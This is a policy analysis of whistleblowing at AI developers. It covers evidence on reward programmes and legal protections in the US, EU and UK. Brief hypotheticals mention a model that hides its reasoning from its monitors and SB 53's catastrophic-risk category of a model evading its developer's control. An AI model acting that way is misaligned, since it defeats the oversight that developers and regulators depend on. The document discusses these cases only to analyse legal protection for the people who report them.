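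Because all 30 spoke up, the study cannot show what stops other employees from reporting. Suppose 100 employees at each of two companies know about a violation. At the first, 90 fear retaliation and five of them report, as do five of the ten who are not afraid. At the second, 50 fear retaliation and five of them report, as do five of the other 50. A researcher who studied only the whistleblowers would find ten at each company, half of them afraid, and could not tell that fear cut the chance of reporting from 50% to under 6% at the first and had no effect at the second.

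Moral motives may also have been just as common among colleagues who said nothing. Beri and Baker recognise this problem and gathered what information they could about those colleagues, but it was too sparse and imprecise to publish. They also note that their results agree with two studies less biased towards famous people. One found that 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry were driven mainly by integrity, justice and altruism, and the other found that British whistleblowers gradually turned to outsiders. This agreement eases the concern about fame, but everyone in those studies had also reported.

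The cases' fame probably distorts the retaliation figure too. A brutal dismissal is more newsworthy than a quiet transfer, so an ordinary employee's risk may be lower than 57% to 67%. With only 30 cases, chance alone could also move a 60% figure by about 18 points in either direction.

### Surveys of AI staff

It has been fairly clear since at least March 2024 that AI staff worry about safety. That month, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a government-commissioned report on their concerns. There is much less evidence on why staff do not report these concerns, and to find out, researchers have to ask those who stayed silent.

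Movchan Agency, a marketing agency, found that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity (Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*).

These reasons are plausible, but the 82% deserves little weight. Mousicos reports it without stating alongside it how many people the agency asked or how it found them, and "AI workers" could include many who have never worked for a frontier developer. The question also covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who let an exaggerated sales claim pass would count. A person who says nothing in a meeting may still write to a manager afterwards. A marketing agency also benefits from numbers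 that make headlines, as this one did.

Wilson and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of AI employees by OAISIS, which found that staff either did not know of reporting channels or feared retaliation if they used them. They give no sample size. One respondent knew of no government channel and believed using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. Another thought anonymously contacting journalists might work best for urgent concerns, but would have preferred a more structured route. The remark about "subtle, indirect consequences" also appears in AIWI's account of its interviews, so the two publications seem to draw at least partly on the same few people.

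AIWI and Coventry University have been surveying staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about what would stop them from speaking up, how they judge a concern, and which reporting channels they know about. AIWI has promised a report, which may provide better evidence, but no results appear to be public yet.

The more anonymous the survey is, the harder it is to confirm that respondents work at these companies. AIWI plans to check this partly through questions that only insiders would know how to answer. It promises "no metadata collection" on its recruitment page, but says further down that the organisers monitor metadata on how people complete the survey. A nervous employee might notice the inconsistency and close the page, and the survey would then lose a respondent whose answers matter most.

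## Do rewards or a legal duty bring in more reports?

Lawmakers could change employees' incentives by paying those who report, or by creating a legal duty to report and penalising those who don't. There is fairly good evidence on rewards because the US has paid for information about fraud since the Civil War. There is much less evidence on legal duties.

### How the award programmes work

The SEC's programme, which Congress created in 2010, is the usual model for proposals in AI. An award involves five steps, which the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes:

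1. Someone voluntarily gives the SEC original information, meaning information from their own knowledge or analysis.
2. SEC staff use it to open an investigation or to advance one already under way.
3. The SEC wins a case with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million.
4. The person applies for an award, and the SEC sets it at 10% to 30% of the sanctions. If several people qualify, they divide this share.
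5. The SEC pays out the share of whatever money it collects.

Many people who apply for an SEC award receive nothing. In the financial year ending September 2025, the SEC gave awards to 48 people and refused 275. One successful applicant had explained complicated transactions and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had not collected anything from the violator.

If the largest possible award is $5 million or less, the SEC normally pays the full 30%, provided the person was not involved in the violation, did not unreasonably delay reporting and did not interfere with the company's reporting system. In larger cases, it considers how significant the information was and how much the person helped. Reporting to the company first can increase the award.

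The whistleblower must also provide the information voluntarily. Someone who waits until the SEC asks about the matter generally gets no award, so an employee who expects a subpoena has a financial reason to report before it arrives.

| Financial year | Tips to the SEC | People given awards | Total awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | over $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | over $60 million |
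| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | over $158 million |

The 2024 total comes from the law firm Phillips & Cohen, and the 2026 figures from Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). The number of tips is misleading because two people sent over 14,000 of them in 2024 and about 12,000 in 2025. Without those two people's tips, the number rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 in 2024 to about 15,000 in 2025.

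Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, thought the SEC was still stingy despite the recovery in awards. Future awards may be smaller because the sanctions that fund them have fallen sharply. The SEC reported $1.095 billion in monetary relief for 2026, down from $17.9 billion the year before.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, runs a similar programme. It has awarded over $580 million since 2014, according to A&O Shearman's *CFTC Adopts 30 Percent Presumption For Smaller Whistleblower Awards* (2026). In October 2026 it began to presume a 30% award in cases with sanctions of up to about $16.66 million. The presumption should make payments easier for whistleblowers to predict, and the CFTC expects it to cover 82% of successful claims.

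The False Claims Act covers fraud against the federal government and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The Department of Justice investigates in secret and then decides whether to join the case. If the case succeeds, the person who sued receives 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Private citizens filed 12,643 of these lawsuits between 1987 and 2018 and received over $7 billion, according to *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021).

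### Do people report more when someone pays them?

Researchers can rarely see the tips that an agency receives, but False Claims Act lawsuits leave court records. Dey and colleagues studied more than 5,000 of these lawsuits, filed from 1994 to 2012. Three appeals-court decisions in that period increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain. Each decision bound only the district courts in one region, so the researchers could compare changes in those districts with changes elsewhere.

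The affected districts received 6.9% more lawsuits. This is fairly strong evidence that money caused the increase, because whistleblowers did not choose where or when the judges raised the payments. The increase is modest, but the courts had only raised an existing reward. Introducing a reward where there was none might have a larger effect.

A study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales suggests that rewards bring in more reports. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) cites its finding that employees exposed 41% of corporate frauds in sectors where they could receive a reward under the False Claims Act, and 14% in other sectors. The comparison is rough, since sectors that do a lot of business with the government, such as healthcare, differ from others in many ways besides the reward.

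Butler and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played managers, employees or members of the public. A manager could break the law to benefit themselves and the employees at the public's expense. If an employee reported this, the manager automatically paid a penalty. Reporting left the employee poorer in some versions of the experiment and richer in others, where it earned a reward. Employees were significantly more likely to report when they gained from it.

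Beri and Baker cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier that reached the same conclusion about the experimental evidence. Experiments like Butler and colleagues' are better at showing that money affects whether people report than at showing how much an engineer would need to come forward. In their laboratory, every report succeeded and no participant risked their career.

### What would a legal duty add?

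In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) compared rewards and duties directly. They gave experimental surveys to a representative panel of over 2,000 employees, varying the legal rules for reporting misconduct, including protection from retaliation, a duty to report, fines and rewards. They found that offering money could sometimes reduce reporting, particularly if people already thought the misconduct was serious enough to report anyway. However, saying in a survey that you would report your employer carries none of the risks of actually doing so.

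Schmolke and Utikal (2016) compared rewards for reporting with fines for staying silent in an experiment with real payoffs. According to Butler and colleagues, even modest rewards made people more likely to report.

A legal duty to report would probably have little direct financial effect on the engineer who learns of a skipped test. Suppose the law fined employees $50,000 for failing to report a violation, and there was a 10% chance that anyone would discover the engineer had known. Staying silent would cost the engineer $5,000 on average, while the expected loss from retaliation for reporting is $334,000. The fine would have to be over $3.3 million to match that loss, and few legislatures would fine an employee that much.

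But a duty might still encourage reporting by removing some of the engineer's doubt about whether a skipped test was worth reporting, and by letting the engineer tell colleagues that the law required it. It would also apply to all ten people who knew about the test, so each would have less reason to wait for someone else. Rewards can have a similar effect if the earliest report earns the most. The SEC considers timing when it divides an award, and it reduced eight awards in 2025 because the whistleblowers had waited too long.

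A legal duty can discourage late reports, because anyone who missed the deadline must admit to an offence in order to report. Rewards therefore seem better for employees with a lot to lose, while a duty may be enough for those who mainly need reassurance that they are right to speak. SB 53 requires developers, not individual employees, to report critical incidents.

### Do rewards attract false reports?

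Critics often object that rewards encourage people to report things that are untrue or legal. Award programmes do receive many useless tips, which take up staff time. The SEC can permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in 2025. But Beri and Baker argue that useless tips do little harm to compliance unless they succeed.

To see why, suppose a company that breaks the law has a 40% chance of paying a $10 million fine, while a company that obeys it has a 5% chance of paying the same fine because of a false report. Breaking the law adds 35% of $10 million, or $3.5 million, to the expected fine. Now suppose larger rewards raise the chance of a fine to 50% for companies that break the law and 20% for those that obey it. The authority catches more violators, but breaking the law now adds only $3 million to the expected fine, so companies have less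 reason to obey.

The SEC pays only after it has won a case, so someone who invents a violation is unlikely to profit unless the SEC often punishes innocent companies. Dey and colleagues' results also suggest that higher rewards did not mainly attract bad cases. In the affected districts, the Department of Justice investigated the average case for 36.5% longer. The share of cases it joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that ended in a settlement rose by 3%. Investigators may take longer over a case because it is confusing, and companies sometimes settle weak cases to avoid the cost of a trial. But if most of the additional lawsuits had been worthless, the department would probably have joined a smaller share of them.

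*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, however, describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan suggesting that very large rewards can reduce whistleblowing. This could happen, for example, if so many poor tips came in that good ones were overlooked. If a programme doubled an award from $1 million to $2 million, but the chance that a good tip succeeded fell from 20% to 8%, the expected award would fall from $200,000 to $160,000. An employee who cared mainly about fixing the problem would be even more discouraged.

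Critics also worry that employees will go straight to the government before the company can fix the problem. Mondaq's *New Whistleblower Rules Encourage a Nation of Paid Informants* makes this argument about large rewards in general. Dey and colleagues looked for this effect and found no fall in the share of whistleblowers who had raised the matter internally before suing. This only partly answers the objection, because they could not observe employees who complained internally and never sued. An AI programme could also copy the SEC and pay more to people who report to the company first. That would suit companies with trustworthy reporting systems, but it might endanger employees whose managers are likely to retaliate.

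### Does money weaken moral motives?

A more serious worry is that rewards may crowd out reports made for moral reasons. An employee who would have reported out of conscience may hesitate if everyone will assume it was for the money, and nearly all of the well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample had a moral motive.

Butler and colleagues tested whether rewards make whistleblowers worry about looking greedy by letting members of the public send smiling or frowning faces to employees who reported. If whistleblowers had this worry, rewards should have worked less well when the public could judge those who reported, but the study found no such difference. The public was more likely to send approval to whistleblowers who received a reward, perhaps because the reward suggested that reporting was the right thing to do.

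Public judgement had a separate effect on reporting, which may matter more in AI. The prospect of being judged made employees more likely to report when members of the public knew that the manager's conduct had harmed them, and less likely when the public didn't know. A skipped safety test may harm nobody for years, or ever, so an engineer who reports one might expect more disapproval than approval. Butler and colleagues recommend shielding whistleblowers from public attention in such cases, as well as paying them.

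Beri and Baker report that Wallmeier's review found conflicting experimental evidence on whether rewards crowd out moral motives. Feldman and Lobel's survey is a reason to take the problem seriously. The pharmaceutical whistleblowers with mainly moral motives offer some reassurance, because all of them had filed False Claims Act lawsuits that could have paid them 15% to 25% of the money recovered. The prospect of payment had clearly not destroyed their moral motives, but anyone put off by it would not have been in the study.

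Crowding out seems more likely to reduce the benefit of a large reward than to cancel it. A small reward may be riskier, because offering the engineer $20,000 might make the report look mercenary while covering only a fraction of the expected loss.

### How large should a reward be?

In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards*, Givati (2015) modelled the best size for a reward. According to Beri and Baker's summary, the reward should increase with how much the wrongdoer expects to gain from breaking the law and how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting. Beri and Baker expect both to be high in AI, where a violation might give a company a valuable lead and a whistleblower might sacrifice an unusually lucrative career.

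The reward must also be smaller than the sanction, or a company and an employee could profit by arranging a violation together. Suppose the company faced a fine of $1 million and the whistleblower received $1.5 million. The company could break the law, have the employee report it, pay the fine, and split the remaining $500,000 with the employee. A reward of 30% is well below this limit, but the limit matters when fines are low.

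SB 53 sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation. If California paid the engineer 10% to 30% of that, the award would be $100,000 to $300,000, less than the expected loss of $334,000 even if success were certain. At a 20% chance of success, the award would be worth $20,000 to $60,000 on average, and even the entire fine would be worth $200,000, which is still less than the engineer's loss. A single violation would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules, which require sanctions of more than $1 million.

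The fine needed to cover the engineer's expected loss is $334,000 divided by the chance of success and by the whistleblower's share.

| Chance that the case succeeds | Fine needed with a 10% share | Fine needed with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $33.4 million | $11.1 million |
| 20% | $16.7 million | $5.6 million |
| 50% | $6.7 million | $2.2 million |

These figures are too high for an employee who also wants the problem fixed. If the engineer would give up $1 million to see it fixed, a 20% chance of success is worth $200,000 before any reward. An award of $670,000, about 30% of a $2.2 million fine, would then be enough. But the table leaves out visa problems, legal fees and the years an investigation might take.

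Past awards seem to have compensated ordinary employees fairly well. Dey and colleagues estimate that False Claims Act whistleblowers lost up to 8.6% of their annual income, or about $6,500, and could expect a reward of about $140,000, enough to cover more than 20 years of losses. The same percentage of the engineer's pay is about $48,000, so $140,000 would cover about three years. The 8.6% may also be too low, because Dey and colleagues inferred income from the neighbourhood where each whistleblower lived, and people who take a pay cut don't necessarily move.

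Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers more than 10% to 30% of the fine, unless fines are large enough to provide the extra incentive. At a 20% chance of success, even a 60% share would require a fine of $2.8 million, so raising the percentage alone would not fix SB 53. They also want fines high enough to cancel out the expected gain from breaking the law, which would deter violations.

They caution that auditors and others who already have strong incentives to find wrongdoing may not need the same awards. They also warn that a very generous programme might give AI companies an argument for resisting audits, so lawmakers may do better to apply it to a few laws at first and gradually extend it to others.

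### What could an AI employee claim today?

SB 53 offers no reward for reporting, and no other AI-specific law appears to offer one. Dey and colleagues note that the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive doesn't require member states to pay rewards either. An AI employee who wants a reward therefore has to make a report that qualifies under a programme designed for something else.

The SEC is one possibility. If a publicly traded developer told investors that it tested every model before release, an engineer who could prove that it hadn't might have a securities case. In February 2025 the SEC created a unit that targets fraud involving new technologies, including AI. But under its current chairman, the SEC had brought only one AI-related fraud case by the end of March 2026, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026).

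The Department of Justice began a pilot programme in 2024 that pays whistleblowers a share of the assets offenders forfeit. To qualify, they must report misconduct the government doesn't already know about and must not have taken part in it. The False Claims Act might apply if a company lied about its testing to win a federal contract.

These programmes pay for exposing fraud or other crimes, so an engineer might earn several million dollars for reporting a dangerous omission if the company had misled its investors, but nothing for reporting an equally dangerous one if the company had made its promise only in a published safety framework. A programme that applied directly to AI safety rules would remove this difference, and employees would no longer have to present a safety problem as a financial one.

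Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, proposes that an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI include strong incentives for people who reveal secret projects, modelled on the SEC's programme. He also suggests anonymous channels and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But paying whistleblowers a percentage of the sanction would work poorly if a government ran the secret project, because it would be hard to make that government pay a fine. The other governments would probably have to promise a fixed sum from their own budgets.

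## What protection does the law give an AI employee who reports?

An award, if there is one, comes years after the report. Until then the employee needs to keep their job or get compensation for losing it. In most US states an employer can dismiss someone for any reason that no law forbids, so an employee who reports a danger needs a law that forbids punishing that particular report.

Many older whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. This works well enough for fraud, but a company can do something dangerous with AI without breaking any law, because legislatures have written few rules about it. According to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, such laws did not help the signatories of the Right to Warn letter because the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Suppose a researcher finds that a new model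 hides its reasoning from its monitors, and the company keeps training it. If no rule prohibits this, these older laws would let the company dismiss the researcher for telling a regulator.

Legislatures can narrow this gap by outlawing more kinds of dangerous conduct, or by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone broke a law. California has done some of both.

### California's two laws

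The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) added a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's labour code. It protects a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which include deaths caused by losing control of a model. A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies. An engineer who maintains the computers that run the tests might not, and a recruiter who overhears the researchers talking almost certainly doesn't. Contractors don't qualify either, and a California Assembly analysis lists their removal among the changes to the bill.

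A covered employee can report that the developer has violated its duties under SB 53, such as the duty to comply with its own published framework. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no rule. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

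- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out, for example, a chatbot that encouraged 200 people to harm themselves in separate conversations, because no single incident would injure more than 50 people. Ganz and Koch would prefer a law that didn't list the ways a disaster could happen, so that employees could report a danger nobody had thought of. But SB 53 does protect employees who turn out to be wrong, if they had reasonable cause for their belief.

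SB 53 protects reports to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, even though the office collects incident reports from developers and must accept them from the public. A covered employee would be safer reporting to the Attorney General than to that office.

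The law also bars a frontier developer from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract, including a confidentiality agreement, that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. If OpenAI still used its old exit agreement, the agreement could not lawfully stop a departing safety researcher from telling the Attorney General about a skipped test, though it might still stop the researcher from criticising the company in a newspaper.

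An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report probably contributed to it. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even if the employee had not reported. This means showing that the claim is highly probable, which is much harder than showing that it is more likely than not.

This shift in the burden matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Under a rule like SB 53's, the timing might be enough to show that her objections contributed to her dismissal, and OpenAI would then need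 strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. But SB 53 itself would probably not have helped her, because her concerns don't seem to have involved a catastrophic risk.

An employee who wins a case under SB 53 can recover legal fees. While the case continues, the court can order temporary relief, such as keeping the employee in the job. It must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so, and an appeal does not suspend the order. SB 53 sets no amount for lost pay, but its remedies add to those available under other state laws. Its $1 million penalty is for breaches of developers' safety duties, not for retaliation.

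California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the labour code, fills some of these gaps. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency or a manager, even if reporting is part of the employee's job. It would therefore protect the recruiter for reporting the skipped test as a violation of SB 53, but not for reporting a danger that broke no rule.

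California's general law is stronger than SB 53 in one respect. If an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, the general law presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer has to rebut this. SB 53's chapter has no such presumption, so a safety researcher who reports a violation may do best to rely on both laws.

### New York, Illinois and existing federal law

New York's general whistleblower law protects employees who report law-breaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Ganz and Koch recommend this standard for AI laws and note that only a few states have it. The New York law has no threshold of 50 victims, and it covers former employees and many independent contractors. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and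 serious danger. An employee who wins a retaliation case can get reinstatement, lost pay and, if the retaliation was malicious or wilful, punitive damages.

New York's RAISE Act, its counterpart to SB 53, appears to rely on the state's general whistleblower law instead of adding protections of its own. That may be enough, since the general law covers reports of legal violations and a breach of the RAISE Act is one. Illinois also has a general law that protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, so an employee there who reports one to a government agency would not need an AI-specific statute to be protected.

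Federal law has no equivalent for private employees in general. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report securities fraud and certain other kinds of fraud. Because Anthropic has listed its shares, its staff could use this law if the company misled investors about safety. Another statute protects employees of federal contractors, including for some reports of danger to the public, so it might help staff at AI companies that sell to the government. The House of Representatives had a bill to expand contractors' protections on its calendar for 30 November 2026, according to Newsroom America.

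The history of Sarbanes-Oxley shows that a whistleblower's protection can depend on how the law defines an employee. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covered employees of contractors. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for AIWI and the think tank Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, cites this history to argue that Congress should define coverage broadly from the start.

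### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S. 1792 in the Senate and H.R. 3460 in the House, would create a federal protection specifically for people who report AI risks. It is still a bill. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role, who report one of three things:

- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology;
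- a violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or using AI;
- a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The person only has to reasonably believe that the conduct falls into one of these categories. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to act. The bill would also protect people who testify in or assist an official investigation. Employers could not use a contract to remove these rights or force a dispute into arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case.

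An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not make a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof would work as it does under SB 53. The remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses and legal costs.

An employee who relied on the bill's six-year limit for lawsuits and missed an earlier deadline for the initial complaint might lose the right to sue. The bill would allow a lawsuit up to six years after the retaliation, or three years after the employee learned the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. But it would apply the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law to the initial complaint, and that law allows only 90 days to file one.

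The bill has had bipartisan support since Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

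Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. That won't necessarily hurt the bill's chances, since several of its sponsors are Democrats. But Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain.

Congress could also weaken the protection that California already provides. A draft from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would have added federal whistleblower protections but overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that states could have kept laws of "general applicability", which would probably have included California's general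 whistleblower law. But that law might still have become much less useful to AI employees. If Congress cancelled developers' duty under SB 53 to follow their own frameworks, skipping a promised test would no longer violate SB 53, and an employee who reported it might have no violation to cite.

By November, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she had written with Obernolte, so that it would override only state AI laws that were less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The reworked bill would be much safer for employees in California, though judges might have to decide which of two differently worded laws was stricter.

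### What AIWI wants Congress to change

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but think it leaves out some of the people best placed to report, most importantly outside evaluators. An evaluator at METR, for instance, might discover that a developer had reported only its favourable test results. The evaluator works for METR, whose partnership with the developer may be unpaid, so the evaluator would be neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. They want the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They also want the ban on retaliation to apply to any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract.

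Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond". With those words included, a whistleblower might have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. Suppose a researcher reports that a model can help design a virus, and the company adds a filter that users can easily get around. The company could argue that it responded appropriately and that the law therefore doesn't protect the researcher's report. The problem is less severe than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the researcher needs only a reasonable belief, but nobody knows how courts would interpret the phrase.

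The bill's treatment of equity is also unclear. Courts have disagreed about whether unvested shares count as lost pay, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. Suppose retaliation costs the engineer who earns $557,000 a year one year's pay. Double back pay on the full amount is about $1.1 million, so a 50% chance of winning would cover the loss on average. If the court counted only the cash part of the pay, double back pay would be $480,000 to $624,000. The engineer would then need at least an 89% chance of winning, and at the lower figure even a certain win would not cover the loss. Other damages might make up some of the difference, but an employee deciding whether to report can't rely on them. Gitau and colleagues would explicitly include equity.

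Foreign employees have a more urgent problem. An engineer on a sponsored visa can usually stay in the country for only 60 days after losing a job, and that time would run out long before the Labor Department's 180 days. A large payment several years later would not help much if the engineer's family had already left. Gitau and colleagues propose that an employee with a credible claim of retaliation receive permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. This seems better than higher damages because it would come when the employee needs it.

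Safety researchers face another difficulty because reporting risks is often their job. Employers can argue that someone who reported a risk as part of normal work was "merely doing their job" and so was not a whistleblower. Lawyers call such reports duty speech, and Ganz and Koch want laws to protect them on the same terms as any others. Neither the federal bill nor SB 53's whistleblower chapter mentions duty speech. But the employees SB 53's chapter covers are those responsible for risk, so the chapter would have little purpose if a court excluded their routine reports.

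Gitau and colleagues' other proposals include:

- protecting reports of violations of state AI laws;
- protecting people who help a colleague report or who refuse an illegal order;
- banning agreements that discourage reports, even if the company never enforces them;
- temporary court orders and a 90-day presumption of retaliation, as in California;
- fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison sentences for individuals who deliberately retaliate.

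A company with revenue of $5 billion could be fined up to $50 million per violation. A fine of that size is much more likely to influence a large developer than having to give an engineer back pay.

### Objections to wider protection

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping some information secret. A report about a dangerous model might reveal how the company trained it, which a competitor or foreign government would want to know. SB 53 addresses this by limiting who can receive reports. The law exempts reports from the state's public records law, and the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before sharing them with other parts of government.

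Federal trade secrets law also gives immunity to someone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to an official, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore be protected from dismissal under one statute and still worry about a lawsuit under another.

Secrets could leak from more places under the federal bill, because it protects reports to any of the 535 voting members of Congress. Few of their offices are likely to be secure enough to handle technical details of a frontier model. The bill protects only lawful acts, so it probably would not excuse giving classified information to someone without clearance, but most sensitive information at AI companies is not classified. Directing detailed technical reports to a few secure offices would reduce the risk of leaks without taking away the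 employee's protection.

Protecting disclosures to the press is harder to justify. Gitau and colleagues would protect them if official channels had failed, if using those channels would be futile, or if the danger was serious and imminent. They would exclude classified information. But if an employee mistakenly publishes details that help someone build a weapon, nobody can take them back. In their guide from the same month, Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the analysis of the bill, advise against protecting public disclosures in the US because it would be unprecedented. Such protection would be new for most private employees, but federal law has protected some civil servants who went to the press.

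Wider protection could also make safety teams difficult to manage. Suppose the law protected all concerns raised as part of an employee's job, and presumed that any demotion or dismissal within 90 days of a concern was retaliation. A researcher who raised a concern every month would always be covered by that presumption, so the company would have to justify demoting or dismissing them even if their work was poor. A well-run company should have the records to do this, but the burden might lead some managers to discourage written concerns or keep safety teams small.

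A developer can usually choose whether to give outside evaluators access. If ending a partnership could lead to a retaliation claim, the developer might invite fewer evaluators. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring outside evaluation, or by protecting the individual evaluator's job without obliging the developer to renew the partnership.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly violating its wording. The Directive does not protect people who report a danger unconnected to any breach. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious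 risks, so many of the worst dangers would probably involve a breach.

The Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work, including former employees, job applicants, volunteers and people who work for contractors or suppliers. Outside evaluators therefore have a much better chance of protection than under US law. A person can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. The Directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, for example if the authority has not acted in time or the public faces imminent danger.

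Employees can also prove retaliation more easily. The employee has to show only that they made a report and suffered a disadvantage, and the employer must then prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. An employer cannot use a confidentiality agreement against someone who had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and the same is broadly true of trade secrets. National laws set the compensation, so it varies between countries.

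Authorities normally have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback. Ganz and Koch argue that such deadlines matter because the belief that nobody will act is the main deterrent to whistleblowing. SB 53 sets no deadline for California's Attorney General to respond to an employee.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models and takes reports from employees about suspected breaches by those developers. The office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, but the Directive did not protect employees from retaliation for reporting a breach of the AI Act until more than eight months later. The Directive now treats a report to an EU body like a report to a national authority.

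UK law has protected reports of danger for much longer. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime or a breach of a legal obligation, if they reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. They can report to their employer, to officials on a government list or to a member of Parliament, and to the press under stricter conditions. Agreements that prevent protected reports are void. Compensation for dismissal is not capped, and a tribunal can order the employer to keep paying the employee until the case ends.

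UK protection has two weaknesses. A dismissed employee must show that the report was the main reason for the dismissal, which is harder than showing that it contributed. The UK also has no dedicated AI regulator to receive reports, so someone who learned of an unsafe model at Google DeepMind in London would have a clear right to report it but might not know which official could act on it.

### Could the engineer report safely?

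Suppose the engineer works in California, helps to run safety tests and tells the state's Attorney General that the company skipped one it had promised. Three weeks later, the company dismisses the engineer. SB 53 covers both the engineer's job and the alleged violation. Because the dismissal came within 90 days of the report, the general law would also presume retaliation. The engineer could ask a court for reinstatement while the case continued, and the company would need strong evidence that it had another reason for the dismissal. This is good protection, but the engineer would still have to sue a very rich company to use it.

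If the engineer only maintained the computers, SB 53's whistleblower chapter might not apply, but the general law still would. The case becomes much weaker if the company never promised to run the test. The engineer would then have to show reasonable cause to believe there was a specific danger of catastrophe. That could be difficult because the company skipped the test, so there would be no result showing how dangerous the model was.

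Existing federal law would protect the engineer only if they could connect the skipped test to fraud against investors or to the rules for government contractors. Even the proposed federal act might not help much. The company broke a California law, and the bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so the engineer would instead have to argue that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a danger. The company could answer that another team had run an equivalent test.

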